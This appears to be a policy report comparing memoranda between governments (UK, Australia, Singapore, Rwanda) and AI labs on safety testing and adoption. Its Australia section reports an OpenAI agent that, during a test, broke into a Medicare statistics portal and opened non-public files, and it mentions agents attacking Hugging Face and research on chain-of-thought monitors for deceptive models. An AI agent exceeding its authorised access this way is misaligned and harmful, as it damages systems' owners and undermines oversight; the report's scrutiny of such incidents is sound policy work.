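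The 36-month term also helps. It runs from the last signature until about December 2028, when someone will have to decide whether to renew the agreement. That is a natural occasion to ask what the institute received. The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI have no end date, so either could fall out of use without anyone having to announce it.

The December memorandum is more exact than the vague one from February. DSIT may have become a better negotiator, or it may have found a more willing partner in Google DeepMind, which began as a British firm and had a long relationship with the institute. Because each memorandum is with a different company, it is hard to tell which. A second memorandum with Anthropic or OpenAI would help.

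### The testing came first

UK AISI was working with these labs well before the technology secretary signed any memoranda. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, write that Google DeepMind has partnered with the institute to test the company's most capable models since the institute was founded in November 2023, two years before the memorandum. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* also refers to two years of collaboration and to existing joint work on testing frontier models.

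The memoranda themselves indicate that the other two labs were already working with the institute. One uses the word "continue" to describe the collaboration, and OpenAI's refers to an "existing partnership". The British institute had also begun to work with its American counterpart. In 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum to develop tests for the most advanced models. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* presents this agreement as following through on the Bletchley summit.

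Dating British engagement by signatures with labs would give the wrong history. It would show no engagement until February 2025, when the institute had already been testing models for about a year, and then three increases in ten months. Engagement began with the decision to found the institute and the hiring of people who could do the tests. A signature here mostly shows that a relationship exists and that both sides are happy to be seen in it, which is useful to know but was already clear to anyone who followed the institute's work.

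The wording of the memoranda also does not show which labs give the institute good access. The AI Security Institute has described an exercise with CAISI in which Anthropic and OpenAI provided "in-depth model access", including tools that are not public and details of their safeguards. The two institutes used this access to help the companies find and fix weaknesses. Neither company's memorandum with DSIT has an access clause. The companies may have arranged access in another document or informally, but grading the three memoranda by their access clauses would give both companies zero.

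### Agreements that the institute made itself

On the day DSIT published its memorandum with Google DeepMind, UK AISI and the company announced a separate research memorandum. A second document makes sense because DSIT's covers schools, laboratories and government software, and a research team needs something narrower to work from. But the two documents came from one announcement, which complicates any count of memoranda.

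Both sides have described the research memorandum, but neither reproduced its text in the announcement. According to the AI Security Institute, it provides for shared access to data and ideas, joint publications, and collaboration between the two organisations' teams. Isaac and Larter add that Google DeepMind will share access to its proprietary models, which is not on the institute's list. The omission may be accidental, but of these terms, model access matters most to outsiders.

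One research topic is a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If a model plans to deceive its user, the plan may show up there, so a monitor that reads the reasoning could catch some bad behaviour early. This work continues a collaboration that also involved OpenAI and Anthropic. Another topic is how AI may affect the economy. Researchers will simulate real work tasks, have experts score them, and sort them by features such as complexity to try to predict which jobs will change.

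Isaac and Larter list a third topic, "socioaffective misalignment", that is not in the institute's short announcement. The term means that a model follows its instructions correctly but still behaves in a way that is bad for the person using it. A companion chatbot that keeps a lonely user talking all night would be an example.

These are sensible subjects, and public work on them could help every lab. But they are research, and Google DeepMind describes the new memorandum as broadening a partnership that had centred on testing. The memorandum could succeed by producing good papers, without the institute testing any more models than before.

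The institute's agreement with Microsoft resembles the ministerial ones even less. Microsoft announced it on 5 May 2026, together with its American agreement with CAISI. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes the British part as covering methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and checking whether safeguards work, along with research on how chatbots interact with users in sensitive contexts. The AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* gives the same outline in a few sentences and refers readers to Microsoft's page for more.

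Microsoft says the two agreements together include work to test its frontier models, but its more detailed description of the British one mentions only research. Neither announcement includes a date by which the institute will see a model or a promise of access before release. Microsoft did say it would apply what it learns to how it designs and deploys its systems. This is the step that would make a difference to safety, but outsiders would need before-and-after results to check whether Microsoft had taken it.

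The Microsoft agreement has no adoption side. The announcements mention neither civil service software nor investment. It is therefore a purer example of safety cooperation than any of the three memoranda with DSIT, although it had no ministerial ceremony. Someone who looked for British engagement only in documents signed by ministers would miss it.

### No trials under the OpenAI memorandum

In March 2026, more than seven months after the OpenAI memorandum was signed, the trade press reported that it had apparently produced nothing. The story came from a freedom of information request by Valliance, a consultancy that describes itself as "AI-native". UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* quotes the government's reply that DSIT had "not undertaken any trials under the memorandum of understanding for OpenAI".

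According to *UK OpenAI deal yields no trials after seven months* (Lagonsin, 2026), Valliance asked how many government AI projects had got past the trial stage, which problems officials wanted to tackle first, and how soon the public could expect to benefit from the partnership. Tarek Nseir, a co-founder of Valliance, said that if flagship partnerships showed no visible progress, public trust would erode and businesses would hesitate to adopt AI. As a consultancy, Valliance presumably has a commercial interest in faster adoption. This would explain why it chose these questions, but it does not make the finding wrong.

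A "trial" in this exchange means trying out a product, for example giving an AI assistant to a team of officials to see whether it saves them time. UK AISI's evaluations are separate work. Nobody asked the department how many OpenAI models the institute had evaluated, whether the company had supplied them before release, or whether the new information programme existed, so the reply is not evidence of how much safety testing the institute did.

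The reply covers only one department and only trials "under the memorandum", so even on adoption it is narrower than the headlines. The government was using OpenAI's models before it signed. When the memorandum was announced, GPT-4o already powered Consult, a tool that sorts public responses to government consultations, and OpenAI noted that the government had also built a chatbot on its technology to give small businesses advice from GOV.UK.

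The government has also pointed to work elsewhere. On 18 March 2026, a few days before the trade press reports, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan answered a parliamentary question about the memoranda (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He cited Anthropic's assistant for GOV.UK. He also said that OpenAI was collaborating with the Ministry of Justice to support businesses with AI innovation, and that UK AISI works closely with all three companies to research serious risks.

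His answer and the reply to Valliance can both be true. The Ministry of Justice is a different department, and the government may regard the ministry's work with OpenAI as separate from the memorandum. But then it is odd to offer that work to Parliament as an example of what the partnerships deliver. The OpenAI memorandum mentions justice only as an area that joint work "may include", so nobody can settle whether the project falls under it. The government can therefore cite the project as progress but leave it out when it has to report on the memorandum.

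OpenAI has shown some follow-through on safety, though the link to its signing of the memorandum is weak. It pledged £5.6 million at the AI Impact Summit to the Alignment Project, a UK AISI fund for research on making AI systems act as their designers intend. This brought the total to over £27 million, for some 60 projects, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI's share is substantial, at a fifth of the fund. But Microsoft pledged support at the same time, three months before it announced any agreement with the institute, so a company evidently does not need a memorandum to contribute.

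The clearest result of the three memoranda is the GOV.UK assistant, which DSIT chose Anthropic to build after the company's memorandum mentioned better online services. This kind of result is visible because the government wants people to use what it has built. Safety work leaves fewer public traces, and some of it has to stay confidential, so a search for results will tend to find the commercial ones first. Asking UK AISI how many unreleased models each company had supplied since signing, without asking for the models' names, would be more useful than another request about trials.

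### Critics and the government's replies

The OpenAI memorandum drew criticism within days of its signing. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, called it "very thin on detail". Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal* reports that she wanted to know which public data OpenAI could use for training, and wanted assurance that it would stay in the UK and under British law. She also recalled the Horizon scandal, in which many people who ran Post Office branches were wrongly convicted because of faulty Post Office software.

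A DSIT spokesperson replied that the partnership does not give OpenAI access to government datasets, and that any future decisions, including on procurement, would go through the usual processes. Narayan (2025) gave Parliament much the same answer in September in *OpenAI*, and added that the memorandum does not commit the government to any spending.

This resolves the worry about data, at least as far as the memorandum goes, but does little to answer Onwurah's complaint about detail. The government defended the memorandum by listing things it does not do, and a document that grants no access, involves no spending and binds nobody is close to what she meant by "thin". Computing also pointed out that the text has no targets or measures by which anyone could judge its success. Onwurah's committee later concluded that the government's roadmap for digital services also lacks metrics for assessing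 progress and has no clear delivery plan, Local Government Lawyer reports.

Other critics thought the memorandum would do too much. *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership* (Kirkwood, 2025) argues that such agreements tie public services to American firms, whatever their terms on procurement. It cites an arrangement with Google Cloud from the same month. A government source told the Guardian that this arrangement had not gone out to tender because no money was changing hands. A company that trains civil servants for free has an advantage when bidding for later paid contracts, regardless of any disclaimer in the agreement.

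Evidence to Onwurah's committee gives this argument some support. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, said that officials often do not fully understand what they are buying or how one purchase limits later choices. He was talking about government technology in general, but the same problem seems likely to arise in an agreement to explore uses across many departments.

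At the same hearing, Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, questioned whether the promised benefits of AI in public services are real. She pointed to a government study of 20,000 civil servants, which reported that using Microsoft's Copilot assistant saved them 20 minutes a day. The figure was based only on users' own reports, and people are unreliable judges of how much time they save. A smaller study by the Department for Business and Trade found that the assistant helped with some tasks but made data analysis worse. Marcus also warned that, without overall regulation of AI, public bodies that use these products may end up paying for faults that arise further up the supply chain.

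If Marcus is right about the evidence, the lack of trials looks worse than Valliance suggested, and for a different reason. The government would need careful trials to find out whether OpenAI's products work before spreading them across departments. Skipping trials is mainly a problem if officials adopt the products anyway instead of waiting.

City AM's *Labour’s OpenAI deal lacks transparency* reports concerns among campaigners that the memorandum could bypass independent oversight bodies such as UK AISI. The text only partly supports this. It names UK AISI as the body that might receive more information from OpenAI, but gives it no role in checking an AI tool before a ministry starts to use it, referring instead to the "UK's safety standards and guidelines". The institute is also part of the department that made the deal, so it is less independent than campaigners assume.

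The Ada Lovelace Institute had raised a different concern in February 2025, when the government renamed UK AISI and signed a memorandum with Anthropic in the same week. Its associate director Michael Birtwistle told Meyer that the government no longer seemed to regard bias and discrimination as a priority, and that it was unclear who would deal with those harms if UK AISI did not. The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI fit his reading, since they refer only to "security risks". Google DeepMind's research memorandum and Microsoft's agreement, which came later, are somewhat broader and include work on how chatbots affect their users, but neither company's announcement mentions discrimination.

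Kirkwood goes further and regards the safety work itself as a distraction. In her view, OpenAI's briefings on model risks keep officials busy with "bogus debates about existential risk" while they neglect harms that automated decisions already cause. Someone who agrees with her would not treat more testing of frontier models as a sign that a state takes AI seriously. Better wording in a memorandum could not resolve this disagreement about which risks matter.

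### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The most serious dispute about a lab's promises to Britain came before Google DeepMind signed its memorandum. On 29 August 2025, a cross-party group of 60 parliamentarians accused the company in a letter of breaking commitments it had made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. PauseAI UK, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, organised the letter and now lists 63 signatories on its website.

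The company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. About three weeks later it published a six-page model card, a document that describes how a company built and tested a model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). A longer report appeared in late June. According to PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), the model card had no substantive detail on outside evaluations, and the company had refused to tell journalists whether bodies such as UK AISI had taken part. The letter's signatories also argue that a company has deployed a model if anyone on the internet can use it, even if the company labels it "experimental".

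The letter is mainly about disclosure and secondarily about access to the model. The complaint about disclosure looks strong. In Seoul, Google had committed to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" are involved in testing, but it published its model card late and declined to answer when reporters asked directly about government testers. The complaint about testing is weaker, because the commitment to involve independent evaluators before deployment applies only "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to the company.

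Google DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its commitments. A spokesperson told Nolan that its models undergo checks by UK AISI and other outside testers, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". The statement did not include a date for those checks. Time magazine, which saw the letter before publication, reported that the company had not given the institute access before release. Both accounts can be correct if the institute tested the model after it became public. Testing after release can still lead to better safeguards, but it cannot inform the decision to launch.

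In July a member of parliament had already asked how the technology secretary assessed Google's compliance in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Replying for the department in *Google*, Feryal Clark (2025) said that the government expected signatories to stand by their agreements, that UK AISI was in discussion with all major developers, and that she welcomed a safety framework Google had recently published. She did not say whether Google had complied, although UK AISI is part of her department and its staff must have known when they first had access to the model. A voluntary promise loses most of its force if the government will not say in public whether the company has kept it.

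The memorandum came less than four months after the letter but does not meet its demands. The parliamentarians asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to provide a timetable for publishing safety reports on future models. The memorandum neither defines deployment nor includes a timetable for those reports.

They also wanted the company to name, for every release, the government bodies and independent testers involved and the dates of their work. There has been a little progress on this outside the memorandum. Isaac and Larter name Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside groups that test the company's models, including Gemini 3, but they give no dates.

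The promise of "priority technical access" does not rule out a repeat of what reportedly happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind could release a model, give it to UK AISI the next day, ahead of every other outside tester, and argue that it had kept its word. The promise might still prevent a repeat, because the institute can now cite a written undertaking when it argues for early access to the next model.

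## Australia's memorandum with Anthropic and the Medicare breach

Australia signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April 2026. Eleven weeks later, an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a government health website. The agent was OpenAI's, so the memorandum did not apply to it. But the breach raises the question of what the memorandum would have required if the agent had been Anthropic's.

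### What the memorandum covers

Tim Ayres, the minister for industry and science, signed the memorandum for the department that houses Australia's AI Safety Institute, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed for the company.

Under the first operative clause, the two sides intend to pursue "technical exchanges and collaborations" with safety and security institutions, including the institute, to reach a shared understanding of the capabilities and risks of new AI systems. The clause does not mention any model, date or test. Under the next clause, Anthropic will explore a larger presence in Australia and work with universities, including on AI safety research.

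The other seven clauses are about the economy. In one, the government and Anthropic will use the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's data on how people use its models, to study the effects of AI on mining and other natural resources, farming, healthcare and finance. Anthropic also "recognises the importance" of expanding Australia's energy supply and welcomes talks about infrastructure planning. The two sides would also forecast how much infrastructure frontier AI will need in the region. Other clauses cover start-ups and worker training, and under the final one, officials and the company would look for good uses of Anthropic's models in the public service.

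The memorandum's firmest promise is that Anthropic "will align its Australian operations" with the government's expectations of data-centre developers, which ministers had published nine days earlier. An outsider could check a building project against those expectations, but would find it much harder to judge whether the company had held enough technical exchanges.

Under its closing disclaimer, the memorandum has no legal effect and gives Anthropic no preference in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions. The bar on regulatory preference mattered in practice by October, when Anthropic was awaiting clearance for a large data centre in which it had agreed to be the main buyer of computing power. The memorandum also commits neither side to any future arrangement, so Anthropic could refuse a later request for a proper testing agreement without breaking any commitment in it.

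### The announcement and the signed text

Anthropic (2026) announced the agreement in stronger terms than the signed text, which does not mention evaluations. The company called work with the AI Safety Institute "central" to the memorandum and said it would "participate in joint safety and security evaluations". The ministers, Ayres and Charlton (2026), were more cautious. Their announcement, *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic*, began with investment and said only that Anthropic intended to work with the institute on understanding advanced capabilities.

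| | Signed text | Anthropic's announcement | Ministers' release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work with the AI Safety Institute | "Technical exchanges and collaborations" | Sharing findings on capabilities and risks; joint evaluations | Understanding "cutting-edge AI capabilities" |
| Early access to models | No clause | Compares the agreement to those in the US, UK and Japan, where it says early access has helped | Not mentioned |
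| Data centres | Anthropic "will align" its operations with government expectations | Exploring investments in line with those expectations | Welcomes the commitment near the top |
| Money | None | AUD$3 million in credits for four research institutions, announced alongside | No sum given |

How a researcher classifies this agreement by its main object depends on which document they use. Anthropic's announcement suggests a testing agreement, while the ministers' release suggests an adoption agreement with a line about safety. The signed text is a mixed memorandum with little on safety. A researcher recording whether the agreement includes joint evaluations would also enter "yes" based on the announcement but "no" based on the text.

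A second source would not necessarily correct the mistake. In *'Better world'*, a report for the Australian news agency AAP, Wong and Shteyman wrote that Anthropic would take part in safety and security evaluations under the agreement. They probably took this from the company's announcement, so it is weak confirmation.

The announcement may still fairly describe what the two sides plan to do. "Collaborations" is broad enough to include joint tests, and the memorandum allows separate arrangements for particular projects. In Britain, Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK AISI in-depth access although neither company's memorandum has an access clause. But the Australian government did not sign the promise of joint evaluations, and Anthropic can drop it without departing from the memorandum. A careful researcher would record the announcement and the memorandum separately and ask the institute whether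 any joint evaluation has happened.

In its press release, Anthropic promised more than its memorandum with Australia contains. The British government did the same when it announced its memorandum with OpenAI, so neither a company's nor a government's publicity is a safe substitute for the text.

On the day of the signing, Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, told AAP that making Anthropic's models safe would not be enough if those of Google, OpenAI and others were not safe. He also urged the government to put real funding into AI instead of relying on a memorandum with no legal force.

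### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in eastern Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of a test. It gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal with figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which reconstructs the events from documents the government tabled in parliament, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

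The damage seems to have been small. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names, and the portal does not hold individuals' private or financial data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

OpenAI's delay in disclosing the breach caused more anger than the breach did. The company had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity that followed its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July, but it told no one in Australia for another four weeks. In early September its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and did not mention the breach. The company later said that Altman had not known about it, although others at OpenAI had.

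On 10 September OpenAI's security team emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the message about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the incident low-impact, and took the portal offline that evening.

The AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email. That afternoon a staffer for the responsible minister had texted the agency's security chief asking whether he had involved the institute. He replied that he had not, because his team had concentrated on the cyber response. The staffer suggested briefing the institute on the Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

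Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time. He criticised OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also look at why the government's systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI apologised in writing four days later. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised in person at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He agreed there that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

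### Whether any agreement required notice

OpenAI does not appear to have had a safety agreement with Australia in June. Ayres and Charlton called the Anthropic memorandum the first arrangement signed under the government's late-2025 AI strategy, the National AI Plan, so OpenAI could not have signed an earlier one under that plan. OpenAI (2025) had launched "OpenAI for Australia" the previous December, but presented it as a company initiative with local partners to build infrastructure and train workers.

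The best evidence comes from the October hearing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*, a Reuters report, says both companies acknowledged that notifying the authorities was at their own discretion. OpenAI could hardly have said this if it had promised to notify Australia of such incidents. Anthropic made the same acknowledgment six months after signing its memorandum.

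The wording of Anthropic's memorandum leads to the same conclusion. If the agent had been Anthropic's, the break-in would have been an obvious subject for a technical exchange about risks, but the text does not require Anthropic to start one, by any deadline or with any particular official. Anthropic also commits to uphold Australia's laws, but that is not a promise to report its own failures, and it remains unclear whether the breach was illegal. The announcement comes a little closer to such a promise. In it, Anthropic said it would share findings on its models' capabilities and risks, so a long silence about a breach would have looked bad. Anthropic told the hearing that its own investigation had found no breaches of Australian government systems, so it has not had to decide whether to report one.

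The memorandum might still have helped informally. A lab that holds regular exchanges with a safety institute has a contact there who would understand the problem. OpenAI sent its message to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and the institute was the last to hear about it. A working relationship could have avoided most of the nine-day delay within the government, but not the weeks OpenAI waited before sending the message.

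A promise of pre-deployment evaluation would probably have done little to prevent the breach. It happened during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation and involved an agent that was not a public product. OpenAI also already had a testing agreement with the American institute. If government evaluators see a model only shortly before release, its developer may have first connected it to the internet months earlier.

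Notice of incidents is a separate commitment, and the main difficulty in drafting one is deciding when the notice period starts. Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, and had been trying to work out a standard to apply. Under a hypothetical rule requiring notice within 72 hours of a lab first recording an incident, OpenAI would have had to write by 15 August at the latest, 26 days before it did. If the 72 hours started only when the lab had finished checking the facts, the email of 10 September might have been on time. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has pointed out that some governments want to hear at once while others prefer a thorough analysis first, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. Singapore's later agreement with Anthropic does mention incident response.

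### What Australia did next

The government set up a taskforce in September and commissioned a rapid review from its own agencies, including the AI Safety Institute. On 10 November Albanese published the review's 18 recommendations, accepted all of them and announced a new AI safety regulator. The government has not published the review itself, apparently for national security reasons.

The regulator would enforce standards that parliament has not yet passed. Developers would have to secure their models at every stage, manage serious risks, publish their safety plans, let outside experts test their systems and quickly report serious incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). They would also have to report "misaligned behavior", meaning actions that conflict with the developer's intentions (ABC News, 2026, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator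 after OpenAI's breach*). The government has not yet set the penalties.

Despite headlines about forcing companies to report hacks, at the beginning of December a lab whose agent broke into an Australian government website still had no specific duty to report it. The relevant recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), asks the government only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Albanese's announcement went further, but the government expected to publish details of the standards by the end of 2026 and bring a bill to parliament in 2027.

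The review also suggests a new criminal offence for a company that develops a harmful model and fails to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. OpenAI seems unlikely to face charges. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

Reports of the November package do not mention a new memorandum with OpenAI. By mid-October the company was helping the government draft recommendations for reporting protocols. It had also offered, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), to develop ways for labs and governments to identify, disclose and respond to such incidents. OpenAI has no signed agreement, but it has publicly offered Australia more on this subject than Anthropic's memorandum contains.

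Counting signatures would miss both that offer and the planned change at the AI Safety Institute, which could matter more. The Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe* tasked the institute with monitoring and testing AI systems, sharing what it learned and advising existing regulators. Under the new plan, it would carry out independent safety assessments of models, and a regulator could penalise companies that refuse them, so the institute would no longer depend on a lab's goodwill for access. The review also calls for it to work more closely with the country's cyber agencies, which is a sensible response to the nine days in September.

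The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, asked where the testers would come from and how anyone would know they were capable. The institute opened only in early 2026 and will need good answers to both questions before the law takes effect.

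## Safety cooperation and product adoption in Singapore and Rwanda

Singapore signed memoranda with three AI companies in 2026, each with a different focus. The May memorandum with OpenAI is about jobs, training and the use of AI products. The June memorandum with Microsoft is about safety research, and the October one with Anthropic covers both safety and adoption. Rwanda signed a memorandum with Anthropic in February, mainly to bring the company's AI model, Claude, into schools, government offices and the health service.

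### Singapore's three agreements

| | OpenAI | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 20 May 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 13 October 2026 |
| Singaporean body | Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) | Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), an agency under MDDI | MDDI |
| Signatory for Singapore | Apparently Chng Kai Fong, permanent secretary | Kiren Kumar, deputy chief executive | Chng Kai Fong, permanent secretary |
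| Signatory for the company | Apparently Denise Dresser, chief revenue officer | Natasha Crampton, chief responsible AI officer | Benjamin Mann, co-founder |
| Stated content | Applied AI lab, training, wider access to AI tools | Safety research, exchange of findings, a white paper on access to frontier models | Exchanges on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response; responsible adoption |
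| Company money | More than S$300 million | None reported | None reported |
| Public text | Apparently none | Apparently none | Apparently none |

Without the texts, outsiders have to rely on press releases and news reports, which may not match what was signed. In its Australian announcement, Anthropic promised joint evaluations that were not in the signed memorandum.

The OpenAI agreement is the easiest to classify, as it is about product adoption. According to MDDI's *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI* (2026), the agreement's centrepiece is an applied AI lab, OpenAI's first outside the United States, with more than 200 technical jobs over the next few years. Many will be for "forward-deployed engineers", who work directly with a customer to build AI into its business. OpenAI will also train mid-career software engineers, run workshops for teachers and small firms,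 and help develop AI applications for public services. Neither the ministry's release nor OpenAI's announcement (2026) mentions testing models for dangerous capabilities.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits $300m to boost AI skills* reported that the S$300 million commitment came without a timeframe, although it looks like the firmest part of the agreement. Much of the money may go to wages. In June, Mothership's *Company behind AI tool Claude looks to establish operations in S'pore* (2026) reported that Anthropic was advertising a post in Singapore at S$307,200 a year or more. At that salary, 200 people would cost about S$61 million a year and use up the commitment in roughly five years. OpenAI's engineers may earn less, but a good part of what the ministry calls a commitment to Singapore's AI ecosystem could still be the cost of staff who help customers use OpenAI's products.

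Microsoft's agreement with Singapore is entirely about safety. CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* describes joint research on AI agents, methods for evaluating models, and safety in several languages. The language research suits Singapore, which has four official languages, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Malay or Tamil. Lee (2026), in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, links the signing to concern about Anthropic's Mythos model.

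IMDA and Microsoft will also write a white paper with the Singapore AI Safety Institute on how governments and infrastructure operators could get access to frontier models. Berita Harian's *IMDA, Microsoft perdalam kerjasama aspek keselamatan AI* gives safety testing as one purpose of such access. Reports of the agreement do not mention any Microsoft model that Singapore will get to test, so for now Singapore is only studying access with Microsoft.

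Under its agreement with Singapore, Anthropic plans technical exchanges with the country's safety and assurance institutions, along with work on skills and data from the Anthropic Economic Index (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*). Michael Sellitto, the company's head of policy for Asia-Pacific, said that Singapore does not receive priority access to unreleased models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety*). Organisations anywhere, including in Singapore, can apply to the company's cyber verification programme.

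Mann gave a good argument for early access when he announced the agreement. He said that when Anthropic trains a new model, "nobody really knows" exactly what it can do, and that working with safety institutes helps to find out.

Singapore's government has asked elsewhere for more than the memorandum provides. In September its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, signed a joint statement by more than 20 leaders that called for mandatory pre-deployment testing, with enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks (CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*). Three weeks later his government signed the memorandum, which does not include early access. It may have accepted what a country of six million people could get. Constantin notes that the European Union, which can request access to frontier models by law, has struggled to obtain it, including for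 Mythos. The joint statement is probably a better guide to what Singapore wants than the memorandum, which probably reflects what Anthropic was willing to give.

The rank of the signatories is a poor guide to how much an agreement has to do with safety. Chng, the ministry's top civil servant, and the minister, Josephine Teo, both attended the OpenAI signing, while a deputy agency head signed the Microsoft agreement, the only one of the three devoted to safety. The jobs of the company representatives are a better guide. OpenAI apparently sent its head of revenue, and Microsoft sent its head of responsible AI.

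A search for memoranda could also easily miss safety cooperation that goes by another name. On the day of the OpenAI signing, Google announced an expanded collaboration with the same ministry. EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, calls it a "National AI Partnership" and lists a secure and trusted AI ecosystem among its aims. Under this arrangement, Google had also completed a white paper with three Singaporean agencies on how governments can use AI agents safely.

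### The demand for "full transparency immediately"

On 13 October, the day Singapore signed with Anthropic, K. Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, told reporters that Singapore and other countries had asked the labs for "full transparency immediately" when something goes wrong. He had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and others that week. He said governments needed to know "in real time" because the companies would be the first to know what had happened (CNA, *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing*). He cited the Medicare breach, which Australia learned about three months late. Asked whether the companies had agreed, he said they had shown "an attitude of cooperation" and that talks were a work in progress.

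As far as public accounts show, Anthropic's memorandum does not commit the company to what he asked for. It lists incident response as a subject for technical exchanges, in which the two sides could agree how quickly Anthropic would report a rogue agent or could discuss how an agency should contain one. Neither side has announced a duty to notify or a deadline.

In answer to Shanmugam, Sellitto said at a press conference the day after the signing that Anthropic was committed to sharing information about cyber incidents as quickly as it responsibly can. This also suggests that the memorandum contains no firmer promise, since he would probably have mentioned one then. The word "responsibly" also lets the company decide how long to investigate before it notifies anyone.

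OpenAI gave much the same answer a day later. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, promised to alert affected organisations in Singapore immediately once the company was confident that an incident had occurred. He gave no deadline and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one, The Straits Times reported. Becoming confident can take a while. Lehane said the review that uncovered the Medicare breach had involved sifting through 50 petabytes of data, and he accepted that OpenAI should have been much faster.

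Two companies with very different memoranda gave Singapore nearly the same assurance. Anthropic's agreement covers incident response, while the published accounts of OpenAI's contain nothing on incidents. The incident clause made no visible difference to what Anthropic would promise in the week of the signing, but it may still lead to a better assurance, since officials now have a regular setting in which to press the company for a deadline.

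Tan Kiat How, a minister of state, told parliament on 7 October that Singapore "cannot just wait for other people to tell us that they are hacking us", and that organisations running critical systems had to protect themselves. A day earlier, Teo had said that no government agency had reported an attack by an unsupervised AI agent, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* (2026).

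On 28 October Wong proposed a small international pilot for reporting AI incidents. Countries would first agree on incident categories and what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. His model was aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* quotes his point that businesses and governments see failures too, so reports need not come only from developers. That would be an advantage over any memorandum with a single lab, which can cover only what that lab notices and chooses to pass on. But the pilot was only a proposal, and it would still be hard to get companies to report embarrassing failures quickly.

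### Rwanda's three-year memorandum

Rwanda and Anthropic signed their memorandum on 17 February 2026. Statements from the government and the company both quote Paula Ingabire, the minister of information and communications technology (ICT) and innovation, but neither names the person who signed. The text of the memorandum does not appear to be public.

Anthropic describes work in three areas. In health, it will support the ministry's plan to eliminate cervical cancer and its efforts to reduce malaria and deaths in childbirth. In government, developers will get Claude and Claude Code, the company's programming tool, along with training and credits for using the models. In education, the memorandum incorporates an agreement from late 2025 that included 2,000 Claude Pro licences for teachers, AI training for public servants, and a learning companion built on Claude for eight African countries.

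The plans for health are the least definite. Elizabeth Kelly, who heads Anthropic's Beneficial Deployments team, told the Rwandan newspaper The New Times that AI "will be explored" as a way to advance the three health goals. Government teams and the company would work out specific applications together. The agreement sets no numerical targets, and Kelly said its success would depend on Rwanda's own development benchmarks. Using those benchmarks makes sense for a country that already has a cervical cancer plan, but it will be hard to separate Claude's contribution from that of vaccines and screening.

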